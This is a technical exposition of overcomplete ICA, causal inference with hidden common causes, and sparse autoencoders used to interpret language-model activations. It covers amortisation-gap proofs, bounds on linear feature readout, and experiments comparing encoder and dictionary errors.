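Causal inference is an application in which A may be all we want. Let x₁ and x₂ be two measured variables, each with its own independent source, s₁ and s₂, and let s₃ be a hidden cause of both. If neither measured variable affects the other, this is the running example. If x₁ also affects x₂ with strength 2, then

x₁ = s₁ + s₃
x₂ = 2x₁ + s₂ + s₃,

and the columns of A are (1,2), (0,1) and (1,3). With sources of equal variance, a regression of x₂ on x₁ gives a coefficient of 2.5, because it attributes part of the hidden cause's influence to x₁. More data will not correct this.

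A change in x₁ that comes from its own source, s₁, changes x₂ by twice as much, so the true effect of x₁ on x₂ is 2, the ratio of the entries in s₁'s column of the mixing matrix. We can't tell from the columns alone whether s₁'s is (1,2) or (1,3), since s₁ and the hidden cause both enter x₁ and x₂, so we know only that the effect is 2 or 3. If causation runs in only one direction, x₂ does not affect x₁, since that would require a column collinear with (1,0). None of this requires knowing the value of the hidden cause for any particular person or cell.

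Ding and colleagues credit a 2008 paper by Patrik Hoyer and co-workers with showing that non-Gaussian data can identify linear causal models with hidden common causes. Measurement error leads to the same kind of mixture, because it adds a source for each measured variable. For five variables with measurement error, Ding and colleagues' method took 75 seconds, while EM took about 30 minutes. EM ran out of memory above seven variables.

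They also applied their method to measurements of 11 proteins in human cells. Of the causal links it reported, 51% were in the accepted network, and it found 55% of the links in that network. An algorithm that ignores measurement error had almost the same precision but found only 24% of the links. EM also had a precision of roughly half and found 61% of the links, but it took 48 hours, compared with 142 seconds for their method.

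In 2026, Wang and Seigal analyzed the same protein data with a single hidden Gaussian cause that can affect every protein. The mixing matrix has 11 rows and 12 columns, and the last column contains the total effects of the hidden cause. They split the data in half and obtained similar last columns from both halves. The proteins praf and pmek most often appeared among the three with the strongest direct influence. The agreement between the halves shows that the estimate is stable but does not establish that such a cause exists.

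### Few sensors and finite samples

*Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models* (2006) calls reliable estimation of the overcomplete matrix the "most formidable problem" for this approach. It suggests that when each hidden cause affects only a few measured variables, ordinary ICA methods may be able to split the data into small independent groups, leaving an overcomplete problem only within each group.

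However, small groups have few sensors and so require high-order cumulants. Two variables with one hidden cause already need the fifth or sixth order if we use a single order. For Gaussian data with variance one, the estimate of the dth cumulant from n observations has a variance of about d!/n. Reducing its standard error to 0.1 takes about 2,400 observations for the fourth cumulant, 72,000 for the sixth and 363 million for the tenth, which is the order that five symmetric sources would need with two sensors. Recordings that mix many sources are often close to Gaussian, so these figures are a reasonable guide, though heavy-tailed data need more observations.

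Adding a sensor can help more than recording for longer. Three measured variables with one hidden common cause have 15 distinct fourth-order cumulants, and the four columns of the mixing matrix have 12 unknown entries. If every source has a nonzero fourth cumulant, the fourth-order cumulants determine the columns for almost every mixing matrix.

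## How does a sparse autoencoder's encoder compare with source inference?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns an overcomplete matrix and a fixed function that computes a sparse code for each observation. Learning the matrix corresponds to finding A, and computing the code corresponds to finding s. Researchers train sparse autoencoders mainly to find out what larger neural networks, such as language models, represent internally.

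At each layer, a network turns its input into a vector x of M numbers, called activations. According to the linear representation hypothesis, x is a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is about dogs. If a_j is the direction of feature j and s_j is its value, then x = As, the same equation as for the voices. If the layer represents more than M features, they are in superposition and the mixture is overcomplete.

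*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the hypothesis by adding a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the activations for a picture of both, although adding the pixels of the first two pictures does not produce the third.

### Encoder and decoder

A sparse autoencoder computes a code ŝ from x and then reconstructs x from the code:

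ŝ = σ(W_e x + b)
x̂ = W_d ŝ + b_d.

The first line is the encoder and the second the decoder. The activation function σ is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The N entries of ŝ are the latents, and the values of W_e x + b, before σ acts on them, are the pre-activations. Training adjusts all the weights to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(ŝ₁ + … + ŝ_N),

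the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. As in sparse coding, the columns of W_d need a fixed length.

If training succeeds, the columns of W_d are the columns a_j of the mixing matrix and the latents are the source values s_j. Sparse coding minimizes almost the same objective but solves a new optimization problem for every x. The encoder instead applies one learned function to all inputs, which is called amortised inference. The function is learned once, and computing each code then takes only a matrix multiplication. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost compared with the best inference for each input.

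Learning the right decoder does not determine what the encoder should return. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, for every continuous encoder with at most K active latents, there is another encoder that reconstructs the data within the same error tolerance but activates different latents on some inputs. The running example has a similar ambiguity at x = (1,1), where only the sparsity penalty favors the code (0,0,1) over (1,1,0).

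### Differences from ICA

ICA assumes independent sources, but features of text often occur together. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which a network may represent by similar directions. The identifiability theorem for A does not cover such features.

A second kind of dependence connects different observations. Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, vision networks divide a picture into patches, and each token or patch has its own x. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, describe training a sparse autoencoder as amortised estimation of the most probable code under a sparse prior. Because the penalty is a sum over patches, this prior treats their codes as independent, and shuffling the patches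 does not change the loss. But in the vision network they studied, a patch's true neighbors predicted its activations better than randomly chosen patches from the same picture did.

The number of features is also unknown. In ICA, the distribution of x determines the number of sources, N, when no source is Gaussian, whereas the designer of a sparse autoencoder chooses the number of latents. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained models with 16,384 to 524,288 latents on the same 2,304-dimensional activations from Google's language model Gemma 2.

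A ReLU also cannot output a negative value, so a sparse autoencoder needs two latents with opposite columns to represent a source that takes both signs, whereas ICA needs only one column. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work that found such opposite pairs in trained dictionaries.

Finally, training a sparse autoencoder does not maximize the likelihood of an ICA model. The likelihood of x averages over all source vectors that could have produced it, while the autoencoder's loss depends on a single code. We saw that sparse coding with a single best guess of the sources can move away from the true matrix even when its prior is correct. The identifiability theorem guarantees that only one matrix fits the distribution of x, but not that minimizing this loss will find it.

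### The rank argument

Even if training finds A exactly, the encoder cannot recover all sparse codes. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves this for an encoder with one linear layer followed by a ReLU. The theorem assumes that the source vectors have at most K active entries, where K is at least 2, and that A satisfies the restricted isometry property with K log(N/K) ≤ M < N. Under these conditions, the encoder always has an amortisation gap.

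For the proof, assume the sources are nonnegative and omit the bias. Let G be the N×N matrix W_e A. Then ŝ = ReLU(Gs).

- If only source j is active, with value 1, latent j must return 1, so G_jj = 1. Every other latent i must return 0, so G_ij ≤ 0.
- If sources i and j are both active with value 1, latent i returns ReLU(G_ii + G_ij). This must equal 1, so G_ij = 0.

G is therefore the identity matrix, which has rank N. But G is the product of an N×M and an M×N matrix, so its rank is at most M. Since M is less than N, no such encoder exists.

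If the sources could take either sign, a single active source would be enough for a contradiction. A ReLU that returns 1 for s_j = 1 returns 0 for s_j = −1, so it doesn't recover even the absolute value of s_j.

The proof does not use the restricted isometry property. The theorem includes this condition so that another method could recover the codes, which makes the encoder responsible for the failure. A small example shows the difference. Turn the third column of the running example around, to (−1,−1), and let at most two of the three nonnegative sources be active. The null space now consists of the multiples of (1,1,1), so moving along the line of solutions raises or lowers all three sources together. Exactly one point on the line has no negative entry and at least one zero:

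s₃ = max(0, −x₁, −x₂), s₁ = x₁ + s₃, s₂ = x₂ + s₃.

These formulas recover every permitted code. An encoder with the rows (1,0), (0,1) and (−½,−½) recovers every code with one active source, but for s = (1,0,2), where x = (−1,−2), it returns (0,0,1.5). By the theorem, other weights would fail on some code too. An encoder with a second layer does not have this problem, because

s₁ = ReLU(x₁ + ReLU(−x₂))
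s₂ = ReLU(x₂ + ReLU(−x₁))
s₃ = ReLU(−x₁ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)).

The two recordings contain all the necessary information, but one layer cannot extract it.

### What a bias changes

O'Neill and colleagues state that their theorem also holds for encoders with a bias, and the proof needs only a small change. If source i has the value c, the pre-activation of latent i is G_ii c + b_i when source i is active alone, and G_ii c + G_ij c′ + b_i when source j is also active with value c′. Both must equal c, so G_ij is zero as before. When source j is active alone, the pre-activation of latent i is b_i and its output must be zero, so b_i ≤ 0 and G_ii = 1 − b_i/c ≥ 1. G is again diagonal with no zeros on the diagonal, which is impossible because G does not have full rank.

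The same argument applies to JumpReLU and TopK, two common alternatives to the ReLU. JumpReLU returns the pre-activation if it exceeds a learned threshold and zero otherwise. TopK keeps the K largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Neither changes the pre-activations it keeps, so comparing the same two codes again gives G_ij = 0. If each source can take at least two different positive values, then G_ii = 1 and b_i = 0, so G is the identity.

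A negative bias does help if we only want to know which sources are active. It prevents a latent from activating on weak interference from other sources, so the off-diagonal entries of G only have to be small rather than zero.

### Typical codes

How small can they be? If G has rank M and ones on its diagonal, the squares of all its entries add up to at least N²/M. The average squared off-diagonal entry is therefore at least

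(N − M)/(M(N − 1)),

which is close to 1/M when N is much larger than M. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for the layers of a language model, the off-diagonal entries are typically at least about 1/64, or 0.016. With two active sources of equal strength, the resulting error may be less than 2%. With 100 active sources of value 1 and random overlaps, the errors partly cancel and add up to about √100/64, or 0.16. The gap that the theorem proves can thus be small or substantial, depending on K.

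Earlier work showed that an autoencoder with one ReLU layer can find the active sources. O'Neill and colleagues explain why this does not contradict their theorem. The earlier results show that the encoder finds the active set with high probability, assuming that the codes come from a suitable random distribution and that the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary. The theorem concerns recovering exact values for every sparse code, so an encoder can in principle fail on some codes and still work well on almost all the codes that occur in practice.

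A sparse autoencoder's encoder may be more accurate on some codes than on others. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that an encoder can adapt to feature combinations common in its training data. If two features always occur together there, training does not require the encoder to distinguish them, and it may fail when one of them later occurs alone.

### The limits of one projection

Each latent of a ReLU encoder depends on x only through one weighted sum, w_i·x. Vafaii and colleagues consider binary sources that are active independently, with Gaussian noise added to x. They prove that if column a_i is neither perpendicular to nor collinear with some other column, no function of a single weighted sum, ReLU or otherwise, gives the exact posterior probability that source i is active.

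Two sources are enough to see why. Assume noise of variance one in each dimension. The logarithm of the posterior odds that source 1 is active changes with x in the direction

a₁ − d(x)a₂,

where d(x) is the amount by which the probability of source 2 falls if we learn that source 1 is active. If the columns overlap positively, d(x) is close to zero when x makes it obvious whether source 2 is active, and larger when the evidence is ambiguous. The direction therefore changes from one x to another. A function of w₁·x, however, can only ever change in the direction w₁.

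The factor d(x) measures explaining away. The result does not require more sources than dimensions. With noise, a one-layer encoder cannot exactly compute the posterior probabilities of even two overlapping sources in two dimensions. Vafaii and colleagues note that their proposition covers ReLU and JumpReLU but not TopK, where each latent depends on all the pre-activations because the largest suppress the others.

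### What one threshold can do

The most direct encoder uses the columns of A as its weights. Suppose that all columns have unit length, that any two of them have an inner product of at most μ in absolute value, and that active sources have values between 1 and R. The pre-activation of latent j is

a_j·x = s_j + Σ_{i≠j} (a_j·a_i)s_i,

the source value plus interference from the other active sources. If source j is active, at most K − 1 others interfere, and the pre-activation is at least 1 − (K−1)μR. If it is inactive, all K active sources may interfere, and the pre-activation is at most KμR. A single threshold separates the two cases whenever KμR < 1 − (K−1)μR, which means

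(2K − 1)μR < 1.

This is the noiseless one-layer case of a theorem in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016). If noise changes each pre-activation by at most ε, the condition becomes (2K − 1)μR + 2ε < 1.

In the running example with unit columns, μ is 0.71, so R must be below 1.41 even when only one voice is active. If the loudness can vary between 1 and 2, the third voice at loudness 2 gives the first latent a pre-activation of 1.41, while the first voice at loudness 1 gives it only 1, so no threshold works. TopK with K = 1 avoids this problem because it compares the latents with one another, and the column collinear with x always has the largest inner product with x. For larger K, TopK only needs R to cover the values within one code. But TopK requires us to know K, and when fewer than K sources are active, it may fill the remaining places with interference.

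If all active values are equal, so that R = 1, the condition is the same as Donoho and Elad's for ℓ1 minimization, K < (1 + 1/μ)/2. But their condition does not depend on R, and ℓ1 minimization returns the exact values. Thresholding leaves an error of up to (K−1)μR in each active value, so an encoder can find the active set without recovering the exact values.

For example, a mixture with K = 2 and R = 2 might have three sources whose unit columns have pairwise inner products of 0.1. The condition holds, since 3 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.6. If s = (1,2,0), the pre-activations are 1.2, 2.1 and 0.3. The table shows the results of applying different methods to them.

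| Method | ŝ₁ | ŝ₂ | ŝ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with bias −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0 |
| TopK with K = 2 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0 |
| TopK and one round of correction | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0 |
| TopK and least squares | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A bias of −0.4 is the smallest in magnitude that sets every inactive latent to zero for all permitted codes, but it also lowers the active latents by 0.4. JumpReLU and TopK avoid this shrinkage but keep the interference. The calculations in the last two rows remove the interference by using the results of the first pass. If source 2 is active with a value near 2, for example, it must have contributed about 0.2 to the first latent. The correction for one latent therefore depends on which others are active.

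### Linear and nonlinear readout

The rank argument shows that a one-layer encoder cannot be exact, but it leaves open how many dimensions the encoder needs to be approximately right. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that x = As. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector w_i such that w_i·x is within ε of s_i for every code s with at most K active sources and values between −1 and 1.

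If any method of recovery is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to K log(N/K) is enough, by the results on ℓ1 minimization. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that M must grow at least like

(K²/log K) log(N/K),

and that K² log N is enough, up to constants that depend on ε. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but linear probes tolerate far fewer active features.

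The upper bound uses random directions. If every overlap is smaller than ε/K, then K active features cause a total interference of less than ε. N random directions need about K² log N dimensions for their overlaps to be that small.

The lower bound must also hold for probes that don't point in the same direction as the features they read. The responses w_i·a_j form a matrix with one row per probe, rank at most M, and diagonal entries close to 1. By a theorem of Noga Alon, if M is too small, such a matrix must have off-diagonal entries larger than ε/K in absolute value. The same holds for every sufficiently large subset of the features, so interfering pairs are common, and some probe must have responses above this threshold to at least 2K other features. At least K of those responses have the same sign, and when these K features are active together, the error exceeds ε.

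Adding a bias and an increasing activation function does not help asymptotically. If σ(w_i·x + b_i) is positive exactly when feature i is active, then w_i·x must be larger for every code with the feature than for any code without it. Garg and colleagues prove essentially the same lower bound for this easier task of finding the active set when features are binary. Their argument covers ReLU encoders but not TopK encoders, because TopK does not treat each latent separately.

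With all constants set to one, these formulas give the 920 and 20,000 dimensions that Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculated for a million features with 100 active. The second number is larger by a factor of K/ln K, or about 22.

The formulas are less informative about this case than the round numbers suggest. Garg and colleagues do not state either figure. Their lower bound for linear probes also assumes that ε is greater than √5·K^(3/2)/√N, which is 2.2 here and so larger than any source value, since none exceeds 1. The version for binary features requires only that K be less than √N, which is true here, but its constant is also unspecified. Their construction with random directions, which gives an upper bound, needs about 4K² ln N/ε² dimensions. For ε = ½ this is 2.2 million, more than the one million needed to give each feature its own dimension.

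### Every code or a typical one

These bounds hold for every sparse code, including those in which all the interference has the same sign. Vompa instead fixes a set of at most K active features and draws the directions at random. Positive and negative interference then mostly cancel. Without noise, all N estimates a_j·x are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

M ≥ (2K/ε²) ln(2N/δ).

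The required number of dimensions now grows in proportion to K instead of K². For a million features with 100 active, ε = ½ and δ = 0.01, it is about 15,300, compared with 2.2 million for the guarantee that covers every code. Both calculations assume random directions, but the directions in a trained network may not be random.

The choice of guarantee matters a lot in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. Among a million random directions, the two closest have an inner product of about 0.11, so the threshold condition covers every code only up to about five active features of equal value. For a typical code with 30 active features of value 1, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.09. The largest pre-activation of an inactive latent is about 0.4 and the smallest of an active latent is about 0.8, so a threshold works well. With 100 active features, these numbers are roughly 0.76 and 0.62,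 and no threshold separates the two groups, even though the layer has about three times as many dimensions as ℓ1 minimization needs.

The comparison also depends on how we measure the error. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines a feature as being in linear superposition if a linear decoder explains at least a share 1 − ε of its variance. For uncorrelated features, the shares that the best linear estimate explains add up to M, as we saw earlier, so at most M/(1 − ε) of them can be in linear superposition. This limit is compatible with the exponential number of features in Garg and colleagues' theorem because a rare feature has a very small variance, so an error can be small in absolute terms but large relative to that variance. For example, an error of 0.1 on every input is harmless if we only want to distinguish 0 from 1. But if the feature is active in one of 10,000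 inputs, the mean squared error is about 100 times the feature's variance.

### Encoders with more than one step

The usual encoder is closely related to ISTA, the iterative algorithm for sparse coding. Starting from s = 0, the first round of ISTA for nonnegative codes computes

ŝ = ReLU(ηAᵀx − ηλ),

which is a one-layer encoder with W_e = ηAᵀ and a bias of −ηλ. In the running example, ISTA needed 28 rounds to silence the first two voices. A trained encoder can choose better weights than the first round of ISTA, but it has to stop there. Vompa describes the TopK encoder in a similar way, as one learned step of iterative hard thresholding, an algorithm that keeps only the K largest entries after each round.

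The second round escapes the rank argument. Its pre-activations are

ηAᵀx + (I − ηAᵀA)ŝ − ηλ,

and ŝ is already a nonlinear function of x. The pre-activations of different inputs no longer have to lie in an M-dimensional flat set. The matrix AᵀA contains the overlaps between columns, so a latent that is already active lowers the pre-activations of others whose columns overlap positively with its own. This is how the fourth row of the table removed most of the interference.

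LISTA, which Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun introduced in 2010, turns a fixed number of such rounds into the layers of a neural network and learns their weights and thresholds. It is still amortised inference, because the same learned function processes every input. The theorem of O'Neill and colleagues therefore applies only to encoders with one layer, not to amortised inference in general. Nelson and colleagues use a similar encoder with several steps because they consider the usual one too simple to solve the sparse coding problem.

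Matching pursuit selects one source at a time. It finds the column with the largest inner product with x, subtracts that column's contribution, and repeats on what remains. In the example from the table, it first chooses source 2, with value 2.1. Subtracting that contribution lowers the inner product for source 1 from 1.2 to 0.99 and that for the inactive source 3 from 0.3 to 0.09, so the second step chooses source 1. Orthogonal matching pursuit also recalculates all the chosen values by least squares after each step, which gives exactly 1 and 2 here. Without noise, least squares gives the exact values whenever the active set is known and its columns are linearly independent. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses such a refit to measure the part of the amortisation gap that comes from inaccurate values.

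Matching pursuit needs at least one step for each active source, so it needs more compute as K grows. Vompa's proposed method, IHT-SAE, adds learned rounds of iterative hard thresholding to a TopK encoder. Each round corrects all the latents together, so the method does not need a separate round for each active source.

Vafaii and colleagues replace the encoder with repeated updates of the probability that each latent is active. A larger inner product between a latent's column and x raises this probability, while other active latents with overlapping columns lower it. Unlike the single function in their proposition, these updates can account for explaining away. They still only approximate the posterior, because they treat the latents as independent given x.

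All these refinements rely on the decoder's columns, and the original LISTA treats the dictionary as given. A sparse autoencoder must instead learn its dictionary and encoder together from the reconstruction error, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues emphasize, so inaccurate codes can also distort the columns.

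## Do sparse autoencoders fail at the encoder or at the dictionary?

A sparse autoencoder can return wrong codes because its dictionary is wrong or because its encoder computes the wrong codes for a good dictionary. Researchers can't tell these causes apart using a language model's activations, because nobody knows the true features. They therefore choose a matrix A and sources s themselves, train autoencoders on x = As alone, and compare the learned dictionary columns and codes with A and s.

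### The mean correlation coefficient

The usual score for this comparison is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Let c_ij be the correlation between source i and latent j over many test observations. The order of the latents is arbitrary, so an algorithm first pairs each source with a different latent, choosing the pairing that makes the total of the absolute correlations as large as possible. With N sources and N latents, and π(i) for the latent paired with source i,

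MCC = (1/N) Σ_i |c_{i,π(i)}|.

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, and taking the absolute value removes the sign, so a score of 1 means that the latents equal the sources up to order, scale and location. The score for a dictionary works the same way, except that the cosine between a learned column and a true column usually replaces the correlation.

The two scores can differ. Suppose someone knows the matrix A of the running example exactly and estimates three independent sources of equal variance with the pseudoinverse. The dictionary score is 1, but each estimate has a correlation of √(2/3) with its source, so the code score is only 0.82. Someone who saw only the code score could not tell whether the error came from the columns or the inference.

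Two unrelated random dictionaries score above zero because the algorithm picks the best of many pairings. They score roughly 0.6 with 16 columns in 8 dimensions, and roughly 0.13 with 4,096 columns in 768 dimensions. Chance therefore inflates scores more in small experiments.

### The case for the encoder

O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-layer encoder has an amortisation gap and also measured it. Their main experiments use N = 16 sources, M = 8 dimensions and K = 3 active sources, in three settings that give the encoder different amounts of help.

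In the first setting, the codes are known and the encoder is trained directly on pairs of x and s. No dictionary is involved, so any error comes from the encoder. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder. The gap was slightly larger in a bigger test, run only in this setting, with N = 1,000, M = 200, K = 20 and 500,000 observations.

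In the second setting the dictionary is known, so the decoder is fixed at A and the encoder learns to minimize the reconstruction error. The deeper encoder again scored almost 10% higher than the one-layer encoder. Solving an optimization problem for each input, with the same A, scored highest.

In the third setting, as in practice, neither is known. Sparse coding, which infers the codes by optimization throughout training, scored more than 10% higher on the codes than any other method. The deeper encoder now had only a slight advantage on the codes, but its dictionary was about 10% better than the ordinary autoencoder's. Per-input optimization had worked very well with the true A, but with the autoencoder's learned dictionary it scored about the same as the ordinary encoder.

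Part of sparse coding's lead may come from its ability to return negative values. The active values follow a standard normal distribution, so half of them are negative, and a ReLU cannot return those. When 3 of 16 sources are active, even a latent that equals its source at every positive value and is zero otherwise has a correlation of only 0.73 with that source. This does not explain the deeper encoder's lead, because it ends in the same activation function as the shallow one.

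O'Neill and colleagues also compared the methods on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. With each method, they learned 16,896 columns from the model's 768-dimensional activations on 406 million tokens. For 500 random features per method, the language model GPT-4o wrote an explanation based on the text that activated the feature most strongly. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which of at least ten new examples would activate the feature. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83 for the deeper encoder and about 0.6 for both the ordinary autoencoder and sparse coding.

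This is good evidence against the worry that more powerful encoders produce uninterpretable features. It is weaker evidence about recovering sources, because a feature can be easy to explain without being a column of the true matrix. Sparse coding, the best method on artificial data, had no advantage here. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to their implementation, which they had not optimized for the task, and say the deeper encoder's lead still needs an explanation. They also list as limitations that their main artificial data had uncorrelated sources with a constant number active, and that they did not test TopK or JumpReLU autoencoders.

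### The case for the dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their artificial data, active sources are uniform between 0 and 1, so signs don't matter. They trained an autoencoder, then kept its dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA, an iterative algorithm that solves the ℓ1 problem separately for each input. They compared the result with FISTA on the true matrix and with DL-FISTA, which learns a dictionary by alternating between computing codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary. The scores below are for ten active sources and 5,000 training observations.

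| Dictionary | Inference | MCC of the codes |
|---|---|---|
| From the autoencoder | its own encoder | about 0.15–0.4 |
| From the autoencoder | FISTA | about 0.15–0.4 |
| From DL-FISTA | FISTA | about 0.75–0.95 |
| True matrix | FISTA | at least 0.95 |

The last row shows that the observations contained enough information. The first two rows show that better inference does not help if the columns are wrong. Starting FISTA from the encoder's codes rather than from zero made no difference after 100 iterations, because the problem is convex and both starts lead to the same optimum. Choosing the best penalty λ across three orders of magnitude raised the score of some autoencoder dictionaries from about 0.25 to 0.4, still far below what the true matrix allowed, so a badly chosen λ was not the cause. The learned columns had the wrong directions. Their lengths were right, and replacing them with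 the true lengths changed nothing.

More data helped DL-FISTA but not the autoencoders. With N = 100, M = 47 and K = 10, its score rose from about 0.5 with 100 observations to 0.98 with 1,000. The ReLU and TopK autoencoders leveled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 observations, and the JumpReLU autoencoder got worse.

But DL-FISTA's score fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 sources, while FISTA on the true matrix remained nearly perfect. With 5,000 sources, the average cosine between learned and true columns was only 0.2 to 0.35 for every method. The encoders also activated the wrong latents at this size. The ReLU encoder activated about 120 latents when ten sources were active, and fewer than 1% of those latents matched an active source. This does not show that the encoder was at fault, because latents are matched to sources using the decoder's columns, and if no column resembles a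 source, there is no correct latent to activate.

The one important exception to the verdict is the TopK autoencoder with 100 sources. Its dictionary columns had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA scored about 0.87 with this dictionary. But the autoencoder's own codes leveled off at 0.35 to 0.45 in the experiment on data size, and only about half of the latents it activated were correct. The comparison isn't exact, because the 0.87 comes from a harder test with combinations of sources that were absent from training, but it suggests that most of the loss in this case occurs in the encoder.

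On real activations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only test whether the codes help to classify text. They trained a simple classifier on each method's codes for eight datasets. For Pythia-70M, a small open language model, average accuracy was 92.38% with DL-FISTA and 92.21% with either autoencoder codes or the raw activations. For Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.79% with DL-FISTA, 94.63% with a TopK autoencoder and 95.62% with the raw activations. DL-FISTA beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six.

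These results show that per-input inference is practical with 16,384 columns. They are weak evidence about what causes the autoencoder's errors, because DL-FISTA changes both the dictionary and the inference, and because a classifier can reach the correct answer by combining many wrong latents.

### The two results are compatible

The experiments differ in several ways that affect the verdict.

| | O'Neill and colleagues | Barin-Pacela and colleagues |
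|---|---|---|
| Sources N | 16, and 1,000 with known codes | 50 to 10,000 |
| Active values | normal, either sign | uniform between 0 and 1 |
| Autoencoders | ReLU | ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, matching pursuit |
| Test data | same distribution as training | also new combinations of sources |
| Clearest evidence | true codes or true matrix supplied | learned dictionary kept, encoder replaced |

Where the experiments overlap, per-input optimization works best with the true matrix in both, and it brings little or no improvement with an ordinary autoencoder's learned dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues saw this second result in their third setting. The encoder limits accuracy when the dictionary's columns are nearly right, as in the TopK autoencoder with 100 sources, and the dictionary limits it when they are far off, as in the large mixtures.

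Nelson and colleagues provide a larger example of the first kind. They trained pairs of autoencoders with different random seeds on artificial data with 4,096 sources in 768 dimensions. For each pair, they measured the similarity between the two dictionaries and the overlap between the latents active in the two codes for the same x, which is the number active in both codes divided by the number active in either. They then recomputed the codes by orthogonal matching pursuit on the learned dictionaries. All the autoencoders in the table allow negative codes, and the multistep encoder applies five rounds of correction, like LISTA.

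| Data and encoder | Agreement of dictionaries | Shared active latents, encoder | Shared active latents, matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, one layer | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Artificial, multistep | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-160M, one layer | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-160M, multistep | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

In the first row, the dictionaries are almost the same, but the encoders agree on only half of the active latents. Matching pursuit recovers most of the rest from the same dictionary columns, so the encoder is clearly the weak part here.

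On real activations the pattern reverses, and the one-layer encoders agree with each other more than matching pursuit does. The multistep encoder lowers agreement, although it reconstructs the activations better. Nelson and colleagues suspect that it is hard to train on such data. Adding a penalty that kept the columns of jointly active latents closer to orthogonal raised the agreement of matching pursuit from 0.40 to 0.47. The dictionaries agreed slightly less with this penalty, so stable codes require more than stable columns.

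A deeper encoder can also fail on new combinations of sources, which O'Neill and colleagues did not test. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to an autoencoder for three sources in two dimensions. During training, sources 1 and 2 occurred together, as did 2 and 3, but never 1 and 3. The deeper encoder recovered the training combinations almost perfectly. It attributed observations of the new pair to combinations from training and so got them completely wrong, a problem that FISTA with a good dictionary does not have.

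### How a poor encoder spoils the dictionary

The earlier example with three unit columns shows how inaccurate codes distort a dictionary that is learned alongside them. The columns have pairwise inner products of 0.1, and for the source values (1,2,0) a one-layer encoder with the true columns as its weights returned (1.2, 2.1, 0). If the decoder also has the true columns, its error is

x − Aŝ = −0.2a₁ − 0.1a₂.

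Training moves each column in the direction of this error, multiplied by the column's latent. The push on the first column is therefore

1.2(−0.2a₁ − 0.1a₂) = −0.24a₁ − 0.12a₂.

The part along a₁ only shortens the column, whose length training keeps fixed, but the part along a₂ tilts the column away from a₂. With nonnegative sources, every observation in which only these two are active tilts it in the same direction, so the error doesn't average out with more data. With the exact codes (1,2,0), the error is zero and the column doesn't move.

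In real training, the encoder's weights also change and may compensate for some of this. But a one-layer encoder cannot be exact on all sparse codes, so some error generally remains. As we saw, classical sparse coding can have a similar bias.

Several of the experiments fit this explanation. O'Neill and colleagues got a better dictionary with a deeper encoder, and in Nelson and colleagues' artificial data the multistep encoder raised the agreement between dictionaries from 0.94 to almost exactly 1. Barin-Pacela and colleagues started DL-FISTA from the TopK autoencoder's dictionary, and the score rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds, whereas a random starting dictionary needed about 50. The autoencoder's dictionary was already close to a good solution, and better codes improved it further. This advantage disappeared with 5,000 or more sources, so inaccurate codes are probably not the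 only obstacle.

### Fragmented visual concepts

The training objective may sometimes be at fault. According to Mencattini and colleagues, the usual penalty treats the patches of an image as independent, which favors fragmentation. Several latents share one concept, and the map of where a latent is active has holes inside the object it should cover.

Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits the code of each patch into two parts. It predicts the first part from the neighboring patches, and a penalty encourages neighbors to have similar values. The second part encodes the rest, such as edges and small objects.

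Mencattini and colleagues tested Spatial-SAE on artificial 16×16 grids with a known dictionary, in 300 matched comparisons for each type of autoencoder. To make the test fairer, they generated the grids by a different process from the one it assumes. The spatial version had the higher MCC in every comparison for TopK, in 98.7% for JumpReLU and in 85.7% for ReLU. With TopK and ReLU, however, it always reconstructed the data less accurately, so a lower reconstruction error does not prove that a dictionary is better. With JumpReLU, the spatial version was better on both measures.

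The true dictionary is unknown for activations from the vision network DINOv2, so the evaluation used images in which people had labeled the objects. The score for each kind of object was the F1 of the latent that best detected it, divided by the F1 of a supervised linear classifier. For TopK, this ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. The loss in reconstruction was largest for fine detail that changes from patch to patch.

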